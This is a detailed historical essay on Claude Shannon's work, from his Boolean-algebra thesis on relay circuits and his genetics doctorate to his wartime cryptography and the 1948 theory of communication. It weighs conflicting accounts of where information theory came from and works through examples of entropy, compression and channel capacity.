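# Claude Shannon's working life, from Michigan and MIT to Bell Labs and information theory

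## Education and the thesis on switching circuits, 1932–1940

Claude Elwood Shannon (30 April 1916 – 24 February 2001) was an American mathematician and engineer who founded information theory, the mathematical study of how far one can compress messages and how fast one can send them reliably. He grew up in Gaylord, Michigan, and earned two bachelor's degrees at the University of Michigan in 1936. That year he moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he finished a master's thesis in 1937 and a doctorate in 1940. After some months at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he joined Bell Telephone Laboratories, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, where he worked from 1941 to 1956. During the war he worked on anti-aircraft fire control and cryptography, and in 1948 he published "A Mathematical Theory of Communication". He returned to MIT as a visiting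 professor in 1956, held a permanent post from 1958 and retired in 1978. The dates come from the encyclopedia entry *Shannon, Claude Elwood* and the obituary *Claude Elwood Shannon 1916–2001* by the Oxford mathematician Ioan James (2014).

Shannon entered Michigan in 1932 and studied both electrical engineering and mathematics, by his own account because he wasn't sure which he liked better and the courses overlapped. One elective mattered as much to his later work as either degree. Havey (2022), in *The Elegant Philosophy of Ones and Zeros*, an article drawn from the university's archives, identifies it as Philosophy 33, Introduction to Logic, in which students put arguments into symbols and tested whether they were valid. The course introduced Shannon to the work of George Boole, the nineteenth-century English mathematician who had written logic as a kind of algebra. In 1936 Shannon saw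 a postcard on a bulletin board advertising a job at MIT, and he took the job.

Shannon's job at MIT was to look after the differential analyzer, a mechanical computer built under Vannevar Bush, the dean of engineering. It solved differential equations, which relate a quantity to its rate of change. The rotation of each shaft represented one variable, and gears and spinning discs performed the mathematical operations. Visiting scientists brought their equations, and Shannon rearranged the linkages to match. A separate electrical circuit controlled the machine. It had over a hundred relays, according to Guizzo's history of information theory, *The Essential Message* (2003). Shannon said in 1987 that the relays caught his interest because he already knew some symbolic logic and saw that Boole's algebra was "just the thing" for them.

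Guizzo adds a second influence, a summer at Bell Labs in 1937, when the telephone business relied on relays. This is plausible, but Shannon submitted the thesis on 10 August 1937, so he can have had at most a couple of months of telephone engineering there before finishing it. In his own recollection, he mentions only the analyzer and the library.

### Relays and Boole's algebra

A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet. Current in a coil pulls a metal arm, which opens or closes contacts in another circuit. When the coil has current, a "make" contact closes and a "break" contact opens. Since the contacts of one relay can feed the coil of another, engineers could chain relays into circuits that reacted to what other circuits had done. An automatic telephone exchange used thousands of relays.

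Designing such a circuit was slow work. Designers usually satisfied one requirement, then added contacts until the circuit met the rest. The result was seldom the simplest circuit possible, and it often contained hidden "sneak circuits", unintended paths for current.

Boole's algebra, in the form Shannon needed, uses letters for statements that are either true (1) or false (0). X + Y means "X or Y", XY means "X and Y", and X′ means "not X". Most of the rules match school arithmetic, such as 0 + 1 = 1 and 1 × 0 = 0. The exception is 1 + 1 = 1, because "X or Y" is true when both statements are true. Since each letter has only two possible values, anyone can prove a law of this algebra by trying every case, a method logicians call perfect induction.

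### The master's thesis

Shannon (1937), in *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits*, starts with circuits and introduces logic only afterwards. The path between two terminals of a network of switches is always either open or closed. Shannon gave each path a variable, its hindrance, which is 0 when the path is closed and 1 when it is open. He used a plus sign for connection in series, one part after the other, and a product for connection in parallel, side by side. The postulates then describe how circuits behave. For example, 1 + 1 = 1 because two open circuits in series form an open circuit.

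| Symbol | In a relay circuit | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A closed circuit | A false statement |
| 1 | An open circuit | A true statement |
| X + Y | X and Y in series | X or Y is true |
| XY | X and Y in parallel | X and Y are both true |
| X′ | Open when X is closed, closed when X is open | X is false |

Engineers later reversed this convention. A Bell Labs paper, *Synthesis of Series-Parallel Network Switching Functions* (1958), uses plus for parallel and 1 for a closed circuit, and calls its convention the dual of Shannon's. The two conventions are equivalent, since swapping 0 with 1 and plus with times turns every theorem into another true theorem. Shannon explained in the published version of his thesis, *A Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits* (1938), that he chose his convention because hindrance behaves like impedance, the opposition to current that engineers were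 used to calculating with, and because sums are easier to manipulate than products.

The algebra of circuits matches that of logic if X is read as the statement "this circuit is open". Two switches in series are open if either is open, which corresponds to "or", and two in parallel are open only if both are, which corresponds to "and". Shannon checked his postulates against a standard set for symbolic logic by the mathematician E. V. Huntington and found that they matched. Every theorem that logicians had proved about true and false statements therefore also held for relays, so he could take the theorems he needed from books on logic.

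One of the theorems shows what this was good for:

(X + Y)(X + Z) = X + YZ

In the equation (X + Y)(X + Z) = X + YZ, the left side describes a circuit with four contacts, arranged as two parallel branches, one with X and Y in series and the other with X and Z in series. The right side needs only three contacts, with X in series with a parallel pair, Y and Z. Checking both values of X proves that the circuits behave alike. If X is 1 (open), both sides equal 1. If X is 0 (closed), both sides reduce to YZ. Current therefore passes through either circuit when X is closed and at least one of Y and Z is closed. This law does not hold in ordinary arithmetic, where setting every letter to 1 gives 4 on the left and 2 on the right, so an engineer relying on school algebra would not have found the simpler circuit.

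Each letter in an expression stands for one contact on a relay or switch, so shortening the expression removes contacts from the circuit. In a larger example from the thesis, Shannon reduces a 13-letter expression to W + X + Y + ZS′V, which has six letters.

Shannon also showed in the thesis that a circuit exists for any behaviour that can be specified as a list of cases (open for these settings of the switches, closed for those), because every such behaviour has an expression. With n switches there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such behaviours, or 16 for two switches and 256 for three. He found that the behaviour needing the most contacts is that of a light that each of n switches can turn on or off, whatever the positions of the others. Built only from series and parallel connections, this circuit needs 3·2ⁿ⁻¹ − 2 contacts, or 46 for five switches. He also found a different kind of network for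 it that needs 4(n − 1) contacts, or 16 for five switches.

The most inventive piece of engineering in the thesis is a network for functions that depend only on how many switches are closed, not which ones. The network has a set of horizontal levels, and the line enters at the bottom. At each switch in turn, the line moves up a level if the switch is closed and stays on the same level if it is open. After the last switch, the line has risen one level for each closed switch, and the designer connects the output to whichever levels should complete the circuit.

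Shannon closed with five sample circuits. The first, a "selective circuit", operates a relay when exactly one, three or four of four other relays have operated. It needed 20 contacts in series-parallel form, 15 with the network of levels, and 14 after a further trick. The second is an electric combination lock with five buttons, which opens on one sequence and sounds an alarm on any mistake. One step requires pressing two buttons at once, so Shannon added a time-delay relay to allow for small differences in timing. A third circuit counts the votes of twelve people and lights one of thirteen lamps, numbered 0 to 12.

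The fourth circuit, the adder, works in base two, where every digit is 0 or 1 and a two-position switch can hold it. Two rows of switches hold the numbers, and a row of relays shows the sum. In the right-hand column, the sum digit is 1 if exactly one of the two digits is 1, and there is a carry if both are. Every later column has three digits to combine, because it includes the carry from the column to its right. Its sum digit is 1 if one or all three of them are 1, and there is a carry if two or three are. For example, 3 + 3 is 11 + 11 in base two. The right column gives 0 and carries 1. The next column has three 1s, so it gives 1 and carries 1. The result is 110, or 6. Both rules depend only on how many digits are 1, so the network of levels handles them directly.

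The fifth design is the most ambitious, a machine to print the smallest factor of every whole number up to 100 million, or mark the number as prime. Shannon mentioned J. P. Kulik, who spent 20 years making such a table by hand, with so many errors that it was not worth publishing. The machine would skip multiples of 2, 3 and 5 and test about five numbers a second, finishing in about two months (62 days for the remaining 26.7 million numbers). The published version omits this machine and the vote counter but includes the other three.

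Before the examples in his 1937 thesis, Shannon wrote that relays can automatically carry out any operation that can be described completely in a finite number of steps with words such as "if", "or" and "and". He was not proposing a computer, though the sentence may now read like a description of one. Elsewhere in the thesis he noted that one could also reverse the analogy and use electric circuits to represent logical relations, but he dismissed the results as "of no importance here".

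### How much the thesis founded

Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who had helped to build early American computers, wrote in 1972 that the thesis was a landmark which "helped to change digital circuit design from an art to a science". Some later accounts make a stronger claim. Chiu, Lin and colleagues quote the phrase without "helped to" in *Mathematical Theory of Claude Shannon*, an MIT student history based partly on archive letters, and James also writes that Shannon changed the art into a science. Lytel (1964), in *ABC's of Boolean Algebra*, a handbook for technicians, calls 1938 the turning point between logic as an abstract system and its use in electronics. The referee who read the paper for the American Institute of Electrical Engineers knew of no earlier use of symbolic logic on so practical an engineering problem.

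Before Shannon, Akira Nakashima had developed a theory of relay circuits at the Nippon Electric Company (NEC) in Tokyo, where he designed them. According to Yamada's *History of Research on Switching Theory in Japan* (2004), Nakashima published on the theory from 1934, lectured on it in September 1935, and set out an algebraic design method with his colleague Masao Hanzawa in 1936. The lecture included De Morgan's theorem, the rule for negating a whole expression, which Shannon later took from books on logic.

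Unlike Shannon, Nakashima started from existing circuits. According to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Switching Theory/Relay Circuit Network Theory/Theory of Logical Mathematics*, he extracted principles from his predecessors' designs and treated a contact as an impedance of either zero or infinity. Shannon used the same physical picture, but Nakashima and Hanzawa had not taken a logic course. They worked out their own algebra and only afterwards found that it was Boole's, as the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan recounts in *Mr. Akira Nakashima and Switching Theory*. Relay design then relied on inspiration, and engineers in the field thought of relay designers as "temperamental artists", the IPSJ Computer Museum says. Nakashima wanted to replace inspiration with theory, the same aim for which Goldstine later praised Shannon.

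IEEJ puts his lead over Shannon at two years, counting from his publication in 1936 to Shannon's in 1938. The lead is closer to one year, but still real, if counted to the day Shannon handed in his thesis.

The Russian claim is harder to judge. Chiu and colleagues date the first reports by Victor Shestakov, of Moscow State University, to 1935. James agrees that Shestakov had a similar theory well before Shannon but says it was not published until 1941. Shestakov may deserve credit for the idea, but nobody outside Moscow could have learned of it from an unpublished theory. The same applies to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who saw in 1886 that electrical switches could carry out logical operations. According to History of Information's *Shannon's "Symbolic Analysis of Relay and Switching Circuits"*, circuit diagrams for a machine that would do this survive from his student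 Allan Marquand, but neither man published on it.

Shannon seems not to have known of this work, judging by his reference lists. The thesis has six entries and the 1938 paper four, all on logic or mathematics. Neither list includes Nakashima or any other earlier work on relay circuits. These lists can't prove that he was unaware of it, but they fit his own account of going to the library for every book he could find on symbolic logic.

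Shannon was not the first to express relay circuits in algebra, though he seems to have done so independently. The phrase "from an art to a science" is also somewhat exaggerated. Shannon promised that his method could always find the simplest series-parallel circuit, but he supplied only a set of theorems sufficient for the purpose, with no procedure for choosing which to apply next. He said that simplification took "a little practice" and that how far it went depended somewhat on the designer's ingenuity. Digital computing also did not begin with his thesis, since Konrad Zuse started building his Z1 computer in Berlin in 1936, before Shannon had written it.

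The thesis reached readers through a paper in the main journal of American electrical engineers, published just as they were using more and more relays in their machines. The paper included worked designs that they could copy. Samuel Caldwell, one of three MIT teachers whom Shannon thanked in 1938, later wrote a textbook on switching circuits and credited the thesis with giving designers scientific methods to supplement their skill. Chiu and colleagues conclude that the idea was not especially hard to have, given how many people had it, and that Shannon's version spread because technology was ready for it. Shannon came close to agreeing when an interviewer asked about the connection between logic and switching circuits, replying, "Oh, it's trivial! Once you make it!"

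### The dates of the thesis and the prize

Accounts date the thesis to 1936, 1937 or 1940. MIT's catalogue lists it as Shannon (1940), *A symbolic analysis of relay and switching circuits*, while Havey gives 1936. The title page carries both "August 10, 1937", the date of submission, and "1940", most likely the year in which MIT conferred the degree. Nothing supports 1936. Shannon only left Michigan that year, and Havey's own article says he worked on the analyzer for three years before the idea came, which fits neither 1936 nor 1937. James says Shannon moved to the mathematics department and wrote the thesis there. His supervisor, Frank L. Hitchcock, was a mathematician, but the title page shows that Shannon submitted the thesis in electrical engineering.

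The paper won the Alfred Noble Prize, an American engineering award for young authors that is unrelated to the Nobel prizes. James dates the award to 1939, while *Shannon, Claude Elwood* dates it to 1940. The earlier date is correct, because Shannon wrote to Bush on 13 December 1939 that he had received the prize. He said he had nearly fainted at the news and had a "sneaking suspicion" that Bush was behind it. Chiu and colleagues, who quote the letter, think Bush had put the work forward without telling him. MIT's student newspaper reported the prize on 6 February 1940, which may explain the later date.

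### The doctorate in genetics

Bush also chose the subject of Shannon's doctorate. He was about to become president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which ran a genetics laboratory at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. He reasoned that if a special algebra had worked for relays, another might work for heredity. Shannon was new to genetics, and Bush wrote that Shannon "did not even know what the words meant". Shannon spent the summer of 1939 at Cold Spring Harbor under the geneticist Barbara Burks and submitted "An Algebra for Theoretical Genetics" to the mathematics department in the spring of 1940.

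The symbols in this algebra stood for populations, each described by the proportions of its genetic types, and the operations stood for populations mixing or interbreeding. The calculation is easy for one gene. If a fraction p of the copies of a gene in a population are type A, then under random mating a fraction p² of the next generation inherits A from both parents. The calculation is much harder for several genes on the same chromosome, because they tend to be inherited together. Shannon's main new result was a general formula for three such linked genes after any number of generations of random mating.

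Much of the rest was not new. James notes that the thesis overlapped with early work by J. B. S. Haldane, a founder of population genetics, and that Shannon seemed unaware of this work. Working problems out for himself had not hurt Shannon with relays, because American engineers did not know the rival work either. But geneticists already had a mathematical literature, and a newcomer with unfamiliar notation needed to show them what it added, which Shannon never tried to do. The thesis stayed unpublished until 1993. By then other people had independently found most of its results, so Shannon lost the credit for what was new in it, and it had no chance to influence the field.

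Shannon did little to promote either thesis, which makes it fair to compare their reception. Chiu and colleagues attribute the difference to circumstances, since engineers had an immediate use for the switching work and nobody in genetics took up the algebra. Guizzo writes that Shannon had enjoyed being a geneticist for a while but did not plan to remain one. In February 1939 he had already written to Bush that he was working "off and on" on the general properties of systems for sending messages.

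## War work at Bell Labs and the origins of information theory, 1940–1948

Shannon published none of his theory of communication in the nine years between his letter to Bush and the 1948 paper, which is partly why people still disagree about where the theory came from.

On one view, information theory came almost whole from Shannon. James Gleick, who wrote the popular history *The Information*, told Roberts (2016), in *Claude Shannon, the Father of the Information Age, Turns 1100100*, that the world before Shannon treated information as "vague and unimportant", and that Shannon changed the world so thoroughly that people forgot the old one. In the same article, the engineer David Forney went further, saying Shannon "created a whole field from scratch, from the brow of Zeus".

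Others see more continuity. The historian David Mindell, whom Guizzo quotes, credits Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley, Bell Labs engineers of the 1920s, with laying the groundwork. Robert Fano, an early information theorist at MIT, gives some credit to Norbert Wiener, a mathematician there. In Fano's view, Wiener was the first to tackle noise (random disturbance that makes the received signal differ from the one sent) and to point out that information was in a sense statistical.

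The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie traces information theory to Shannon's wartime work on codes. In *Preface to Claude Shannon's A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (2015), he wrote that readers naturally suppose Shannon developed information theory first and then applied it to codes, when "the situation is quite the reverse".

### Hartley's measure and the 1939 letter

Nyquist had shown in 1924 that sending telegraph signals at a given rate takes a certain bandwidth, or range of frequencies (Monoskop, *Information theory*). Hartley's 1928 paper, "Transmission of Information", proposed a single measure for comparing telegraph, telephone and television. He left meaning out of the measure because a telegraph has to carry messages in languages its operator can't read. He treated a message as a series of choices from a fixed set of symbols, whether a person made them or a ball rolling into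 pockets determined them.

With 26 letters there are 26 possible messages of one letter, 676 of two and 17,576 of three. This count grows much too fast to serve as a measure of information. A telegram of twenty letters ought to carry twice as much as one of ten, but the number of possible messages rises from about 141 trillion to the square of that. Hartley took the logarithm of the number, which turns multiplication into addition. For n symbols from an alphabet of s symbols:

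information = log(sⁿ) = n log s

With logarithms to base ten, the ten-letter telegram measures about 14.15 and the twenty-letter one about 28.3. Another base would change only the unit.

Hartley's formula treats every message as equally likely. It gives the same result for a fair coin as for one that lands heads 99 times in 100, although anyone could guess nearly all of the second coin's tosses in advance. It also does not account for noise or the best way to encode a message, as Shannon later complained.

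Shannon thought he had first read Hartley's paper at Michigan, and he mentioned it in his letter to Bush of February 1939. The letter was about "general systems for the transmission of intelligence", where "intelligence" was the engineers' word for what a signal carries. He wrote that practically all such systems, including telephony, radio, television and telegraphy, fit one general form. So he was already looking for a single theory of communication before he did any war work. But he had not yet brought in probability. He described the message as "arbitrary except for certain frequency limitations", without treating any message as more likely than another.

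### Princeton and anti-aircraft guns

In 1940 Shannon took up a fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton under the German mathematician Hermann Weyl. He told Weyl that he wanted to work on the measurement of information, and they discussed analogies with Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. Shannon later said that he began to treat information as a random process that year. He started with the simplest source he could think of, a tossed coin, and asked whether the results are easier to send if the coin is loaded.

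Shannon dated his results on the efficient coding of such sources to 1940–41, in a note he supplied in March 1984 for the published version of his interview with Price, an engineer who had asked him about the theory's history. If he was right about the year, the central idea came before his work on cryptography, but the evidence for the date is his own word. A manuscript from 1940 would have settled the matter, but Shannon explained in the same note that this date, given for one of his manuscripts in a biography of Turing, was a misprint.

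Shannon joined Bell Labs in the summer of 1941 and worked on fire control, the aiming of anti-aircraft guns. A gun has to fire at where the aircraft will be when the shell arrives. Radar and optical trackers measured the aircraft's position with small errors, so its recorded path zigzagged, and a shell aimed by following the zigzags would miss. Norbert Wiener treated both the path and the errors statistically and worked out the best way to estimate the aircraft's future position from its recorded path. Engineers called his report the "Yellow Peril" because of its yellow cover and difficult mathematics.

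Shannon read Wiener's report with interest. His group at Bell Labs, under Hendrik Bode, found Wiener's solution mathematically perfect but impractical, because it assumed an endless record, while a real tracker might have only a few seconds of data. With Bode and Richard Blackman, Shannon wrote a report proposing a method based on the filters that telephone engineers used. They saw an "obvious analogy" between smoothing out tracking errors and separating a signal from noise. They also described fire control as a special case of the "transmission, manipulation, and utilization of intelligence", which is close to the wording of the 1939 letter. The method came too late for the guns that Bell Labs sent into battle.

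The fire-control work is good evidence that Wiener influenced Shannon. In October 1948, Shannon wrote to Wiener that the second part of his own paper, on continuous signals, was closely related to Wiener's work and cited it several times. But a gunner has to make the best of whatever signal arrives, while a telegraph engineer can also choose how to encode the message before sending it. Fano gives Wiener considerable credit but makes the same distinction between Wiener's work on filtering noise out of a received signal and Shannon's work on preparing the signal so that the message would survive.

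### Encrypted telephone calls and Alan Turing

The Allies also needed a secure telephone link across the Atlantic. The existing one scrambled speech by swapping parts of the voice's frequency range, which the Germans could easily reverse. Bell Labs built a replacement, the X System, which measured the voice signal at regular intervals and rounded each measurement to one of a fixed set of levels. It then added a key to the resulting numbers, a string of random numbers that only the two ends had.

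Shannon's task was to check that this encryption was unbreakable and that its designers had overlooked nothing. He worked without knowing all the details of the system, and he remembered its builders as "the most secret bunch of people in the world".

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had helped to break the German Enigma code, came to Bell Labs in January 1943 to advise on speech scrambling. He stayed in the country for two months and talked with Shannon over lunch and tea. The statistician I. J. Good later told Price that Turing had used a measure much like Shannon's in his work on codes since 1940, so Shannon could have got his from Turing. Shannon's answer to that was "Not at all!" He said that they never talked about cryptography, which wartime secrecy rules restricted, and that they discussed things like the human brain and computing machines instead.

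Elsewhere on the tape, in a passage Guizzo quotes, Shannon recalled that Turing "didn't always believe my ideas" and gave him "a fair amount of negative feedback". Guizzo takes these to be Shannon's ideas about information. If so, Shannon had ideas about information that he could discuss by early 1943, and Turing was a critic of the theory rather than a source for it.

### Perfect secrecy

On 1 September 1945, Shannon finished a classified report, *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography* (Shannon, 1945), which treated codebreaking as a problem in probability. Shannon assumed that an eavesdropper knows the method of encryption but not the key, and has some idea beforehand how likely each message is. Intercepting the coded message, or cryptogram, normally changes those probabilities. He called a system perfectly secret if they stay the same.

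His simplest example has two possible messages, "yes" and "no", and two equally likely keys:

| Message | Cryptogram with key 0 | Cryptogram with key 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (0) | 0 | 1 |
| No (1) | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the eavesdropper thinks there is a 70% chance that the message is "yes", and then intercepts a 0. Either the message was "yes" and the key was 0, with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, or the message was "no" and the key was 1, with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. "Yes" accounts for 0.35 out of 0.50, which is still 70%, so the eavesdropper has learned nothing about the message from the 0.

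For perfect secrecy, the key must be at least as long as the message. There are 2ⁿ possible messages of n binary digits, and the cryptogram must leave all of them possible. Each key turns a given cryptogram back into only one message, so there must be at least 2ⁿ keys. Specifying one of 2ⁿ keys takes n binary digits.

A key shorter than the message lets the eavesdropper learn something about the message. If the sender uses a single key digit for both digits of a two-digit message, the cryptogram 01 can only mean 01 (with key 0) or 10 (with key 1), so the eavesdropper knows that the two digits of the message differ.

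The same thing happens when a key repeats. In one of Shannon's examples, the sender numbers the alphabet from A = 0 and repeatedly adds the key GAH to the message NOW IS THE, which gives TODOSANE. The first and fourth letters, T and O, are five places apart in the alphabet. So are N and I, the letters they stand for, because the sender added G to both and subtracting cancels it. If someone sends two messages with the same key, subtracting one cryptogram from the other removes the key and leaves the difference between two English texts. This is much like a cipher that uses a passage from a book as its key, which Shannon noted codebreakers could usually solve.

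Gilbert Vernam had published the method for an unbreakable cipher in 1926, and the engineers on the X System already relied on it. Shannon proved that the method was perfectly secure, and that no system with a shorter key could be if it had to work whatever the probabilities of the messages. If those probabilities are fixed and known, the sender can compress the messages first and use only enough key for the compressed version.

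Cryptography and communication both depend on redundancy, the part of a text that the statistics of the language already determine. Shannon put the redundancy of English at about half and pointed out that a reader can usually restore a passage with all its vowels missing. Redundancy helps codebreakers because it rules out most of the possible solutions. When a cipher replaces each letter with a fixed substitute, a 30-letter cryptogram nearly always has only one sensible solution, while a 22-letter one usually has several. Compression removes redundancy, and the report already included a worked example, a code that shortens texts in an invented language with four letters by an eighth.

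Shannon published his theory of codes in October 1949, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, where he introduced secrecy as "an interesting application of communication theory". The 1945 report did not open this way. Diffie says the report is twice as long as the article and contains everything in the article and much of the 1948 paper. *Shannon, Claude Elwood* dates the report's declassification to 1957, which matches a stamp on the cover ordering release after twelve years. But Shannon wrote in a footnote to the 1949 article that the report had already been declassified, and he could hardly have published its contents otherwise.

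### What Shannon told Price

Robert Price, a communications engineer, interviewed Shannon at his house in the summer of 1982 and published edited excerpts in 1984. Price suspected that information theory had come out of cryptography. Shannon disagreed, saying that he had begun with information theory, inspired by Hartley, and "used cryptography as a way of legitimatizing the work". He said he had done much of that work at home and was not ready to write up information theory, but for cryptography "you could write up anything in any shape".

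The documents support much of this. The 1939 letter shows that Shannon was interested in communication first. In the 1945 report, he promised a "forthcoming memorandum on the transmission of information" and relied on methods from "the 'Information' paper", as though it already existed. Nobody has found a draft, so he may only have planned it. But he plainly thought of information theory as a separate piece of work by September 1945, which is hard to reconcile with Diffie's view that he developed its concepts to support cryptography.

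Diffie's claim about the written record is better supported. The report is the earliest known document to contain Shannon's probabilistic measure of information, and accounts of his earlier work on the idea depend on what he remembered some forty years later. His memory for dates was not reliable. He told Price that he had turned to codes in about 1943 or 1944, after two or three years on information, but Guizzo writes that he was working on cryptography not long after the war began. When Price pointed out the words "information theory" in the report, Shannon replied, "Oh, did it say that in there?"

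Shannon was also unsure where one of the theory's main tools came from. In 1947 he asked his colleague Brockway McMillan to help him prove a theorem about reliable communication. He sketched a column of points for the messages sent and, to its right, another for what might arrive after noise had altered them, with lines fanning out between the two. When Price later asked whether these "fan diagrams" came from cryptography, Shannon said he had no idea.

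Shannon's 1948 treatment of noise quite possibly drew on his wartime work in cryptography. His 1945 report on cryptography has diagrams like those in the 1948 paper, with messages on the left, cryptograms on the right, and lines for each key joining them. A key and noise are mathematically similar, since each turns the message into something else. Shannon also defined "equivocation" in 1945 as the uncertainty an eavesdropper still has about the message after intercepting the cryptogram, and in 1948 he used the same word for the uncertainty that noise leaves in the receiver. To estimate how hard ordinary ciphers are to solve, he analysed a cipher that matched messages to cryptograms at random, much as he would use randomly chosen codes in 1948 to prove his theorem about noise.

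So cryptography probably gave Shannon more than an excuse to write. He partly conceded this to Price, saying that work on codes had "led back to the good aspects of information theory". Diffie seems right that the war work shaped the theory, especially its treatment of noise, though wrong about where the theory began.

The claim that Shannon created the field from scratch is the hardest to defend, since he named Hartley as his starting point and later stressed Nyquist's importance too. Both men were on the distribution list for Shannon's 1945 report, which cited a memorandum on redundancy and codes that Nyquist had written in May 1944. Gleick's remark that people had thought of information as vague is fair for the general public, but not for Bell Labs, where Hartley had defined a measure of it in 1928.

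Shannon worked out the theory largely alone. McMillan found the 1947 sketch obscure and couldn't help. Barney Oliver, another Bell Labs engineer, was one of the few who heard the ideas early. In Nautilus' *How Information Got Re-Invented*, he recalls being the "mid-wife" for many of them, claiming only to have listened to them.

### The word "entropy"

In 1948 Shannon called his measure of information "entropy", the name physicists use for a measure of disorder. In a well-known story, John von Neumann, the mathematician he had met at Princeton, suggested the name. Von Neumann supposedly said that the formula already had that name in physics, and that "no one really knows what entropy really is", so Shannon would always have the advantage in a debate. The story comes from the physicist Myron Tribus, who said that Shannon told it to him in a private conversation in 1961.

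Shannon told Price in 1982 that he was "quite sure" von Neumann had not suggested the name "entropy" to him, though he could not say where he had got the idea. Price thought Shannon's 1945 report settled the matter because it already contained the word, but the report uses it only in passing. Shannon compared his formula with one by the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann and observed that "most of the entropy formulas contain terms of this type". He called his own quantity a measure of choice, information or uncertainty. As Guizzo notes, the section "Choice, Information and Uncertainty" became "Choice, Uncertainty and Entropy" in the 1948 paper.

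Shannon therefore knew about the connection with physics by September 1945 and adopted the name "entropy" within the next three years. Von Neumann's first reason would not have been new to him by then. Von Neumann could still have encouraged him to use the word, but the only evidence that he did is Tribus's report of what Shannon said in 1961, and the only evidence against it is what Shannon himself said in 1982.

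## What the 1948 paper proved and how it was received

In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon (1948) treated every communication system, from the telegraph to colour television, as a chain of five parts. A source produces a message, and a transmitter turns it into a signal. The signal travels through a channel, such as a pair of wires or a band of radio frequencies, where noise enters. A receiver turns the signal back into a message for the destination, a person or machine.

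Like Hartley, Shannon ignored meaning. He wrote that messages often have meaning, but that it is "irrelevant to the engineering problem". Engineers build a system before anyone knows which messages it will carry, so it has to work for every message the source might produce. They can use the set of possible messages and, in Shannon's theory, the probability of each.

### Entropy and compression

Shannon measured the information from a source by its entropy, the average information per symbol:

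H = −Σ p log₂ p

Shannon calculated it by multiplying the probability p of each symbol by the logarithm of p, adding up the results and reversing the sign. Logarithms to base two give the answer in bits, a word Shannon credited to the statistician John Tukey. A fair coin produces 1 bit per toss. The coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 produces only 0.08 bits, although Hartley's measure gives both coins the same value.

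Shannon showed that his entropy formula is the only kind that meets three requirements. The measure should change smoothly as the probabilities change, rise with the number of equally likely options, and stay the same when one choice is split into two successive ones. But he added that nothing in the theory depended on this argument, and that the real justification for the formula lay in its consequences.

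One of his examples shows the main consequence. A source produces four letters with unequal probabilities, each independent of the last:

| Letter | Probability | Fixed-length code | Shannon's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 00 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 01 | 10 |
| C | 1/8 | 10 | 110 |
| D | 1/8 | 11 | 111 |

The entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits per letter. Eight typical letters contain four As, two Bs, one C and one D. They take 16 digits in the fixed-length code and 14 in Shannon's, or exactly 1.75 per letter. The receiver needs no gaps between letters, because no letter's code is the beginning of another's. The string 0100110 can only be split into 0, 10, 0 and 110, which spells ABAC.

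Here the probabilities are all powers of one half, so the code's average length exactly equals the entropy. For other sources, Shannon encoded long blocks of symbols together. His source coding theorem states that the average number of binary digits per symbol can be made arbitrarily close to the entropy, but cannot fall below it if the receiver is to recover the message. A channel that carries seven binary digits a second can therefore carry four of these letters a second, compared with three and a half using the fixed-length code.

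This is because most possible messages almost never occur. There are 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰⁰, possible messages of 1,000 letters, but nearly every message the source produces has about 500 As, 250 Bs, 125 Cs and 125 Ds. There are only about 2¹⁷⁵⁰ messages like this, so the sender can give each one a number about 1,750 binary digits long. The other messages need longer codes, but the sender uses those so rarely that they hardly affect the average.

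In English, each letter also depends on the ones before it. Shannon imitated this by picking a letter from a book, opening another page, reading until he found the same letter and writing down the one after it. He then repeated this with the new letter. The same method with whole words produced "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer". Samuel Morse had already given the most common letter, E, the shortest code, a single dot. Shannon showed how much further such savings could go. He estimated that English is about half redundant, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long. Guizzo notes that Shannon later raised the figure to 80%.

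### Sending messages through noise

Shannon began his treatment of noise with a channel that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. He calculated how much information gets through by subtracting the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the sender had sent. This uncertainty is 0.081 bits per digit, which leaves 919 bits a second. Subtracting only the ten wrong digits would give 990, but the receiver doesn't know which ten are wrong. That method would also give 500 bits a second for a channel so noisy that every digit was as likely to be wrong as right, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

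A channel's capacity is the highest value this rate can reach over all choices of input. If noise flips one digit in ten, the uncertainty is 0.469 bits per digit and the capacity is about 0.531.

The obvious defence against such noise is repetition. If the sender transmits every digit three times and the receiver takes the majority, a digit comes out wrong only when noise flips at least two of the three copies. This cuts the error rate to 2.8%, but also cuts the speed to a third. Five copies cut the error rate to about 0.9% and the speed to a fifth. Effros and Poor (2017) explain in *Claude Shannon* that many engineers assumed errors could approach zero only if the speed did too.

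Shannon proved that, at any transmission rate below a channel's capacity, a suitable code can make errors as rare as desired without reducing the rate further. No code can do this above capacity.

The limit follows from a count of the likely errors. In a block of 1,000 digits, noise flips about 100, in any of about 2⁴⁶⁹ likely patterns. For the receiver to tell messages apart, each message needs its own set of about 2⁴⁶⁹ received blocks. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, which leaves room for about 2⁵³¹ messages, or 0.531 bits per digit.

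This sets an upper limit but does not show that messages can be packed that tightly. To show that they can, Shannon used codes chosen at random. Suppose the sender and receiver share a list of 2⁴⁰⁰ blocks, one for each message, and each block was made by tossing a coin 1,000 times. The receiver looks for a block on the list that differs from the received one in at most 140 places. The right block nearly always qualifies, because noise seldom flips more than 140 digits. A wrong block typically differs in about 500 places, and the chance that any wrong block on the list comes within 140 is about one in 1.3 million. On average over all such lists, the receiver fails less than once in 10,000 blocks.

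This code carries 400 message digits per block, while repetition carries 333, of which about nine are wrong. In longer blocks, the share of flipped digits stays closer to 10%, so the list can safely grow until the rate approaches 0.531.

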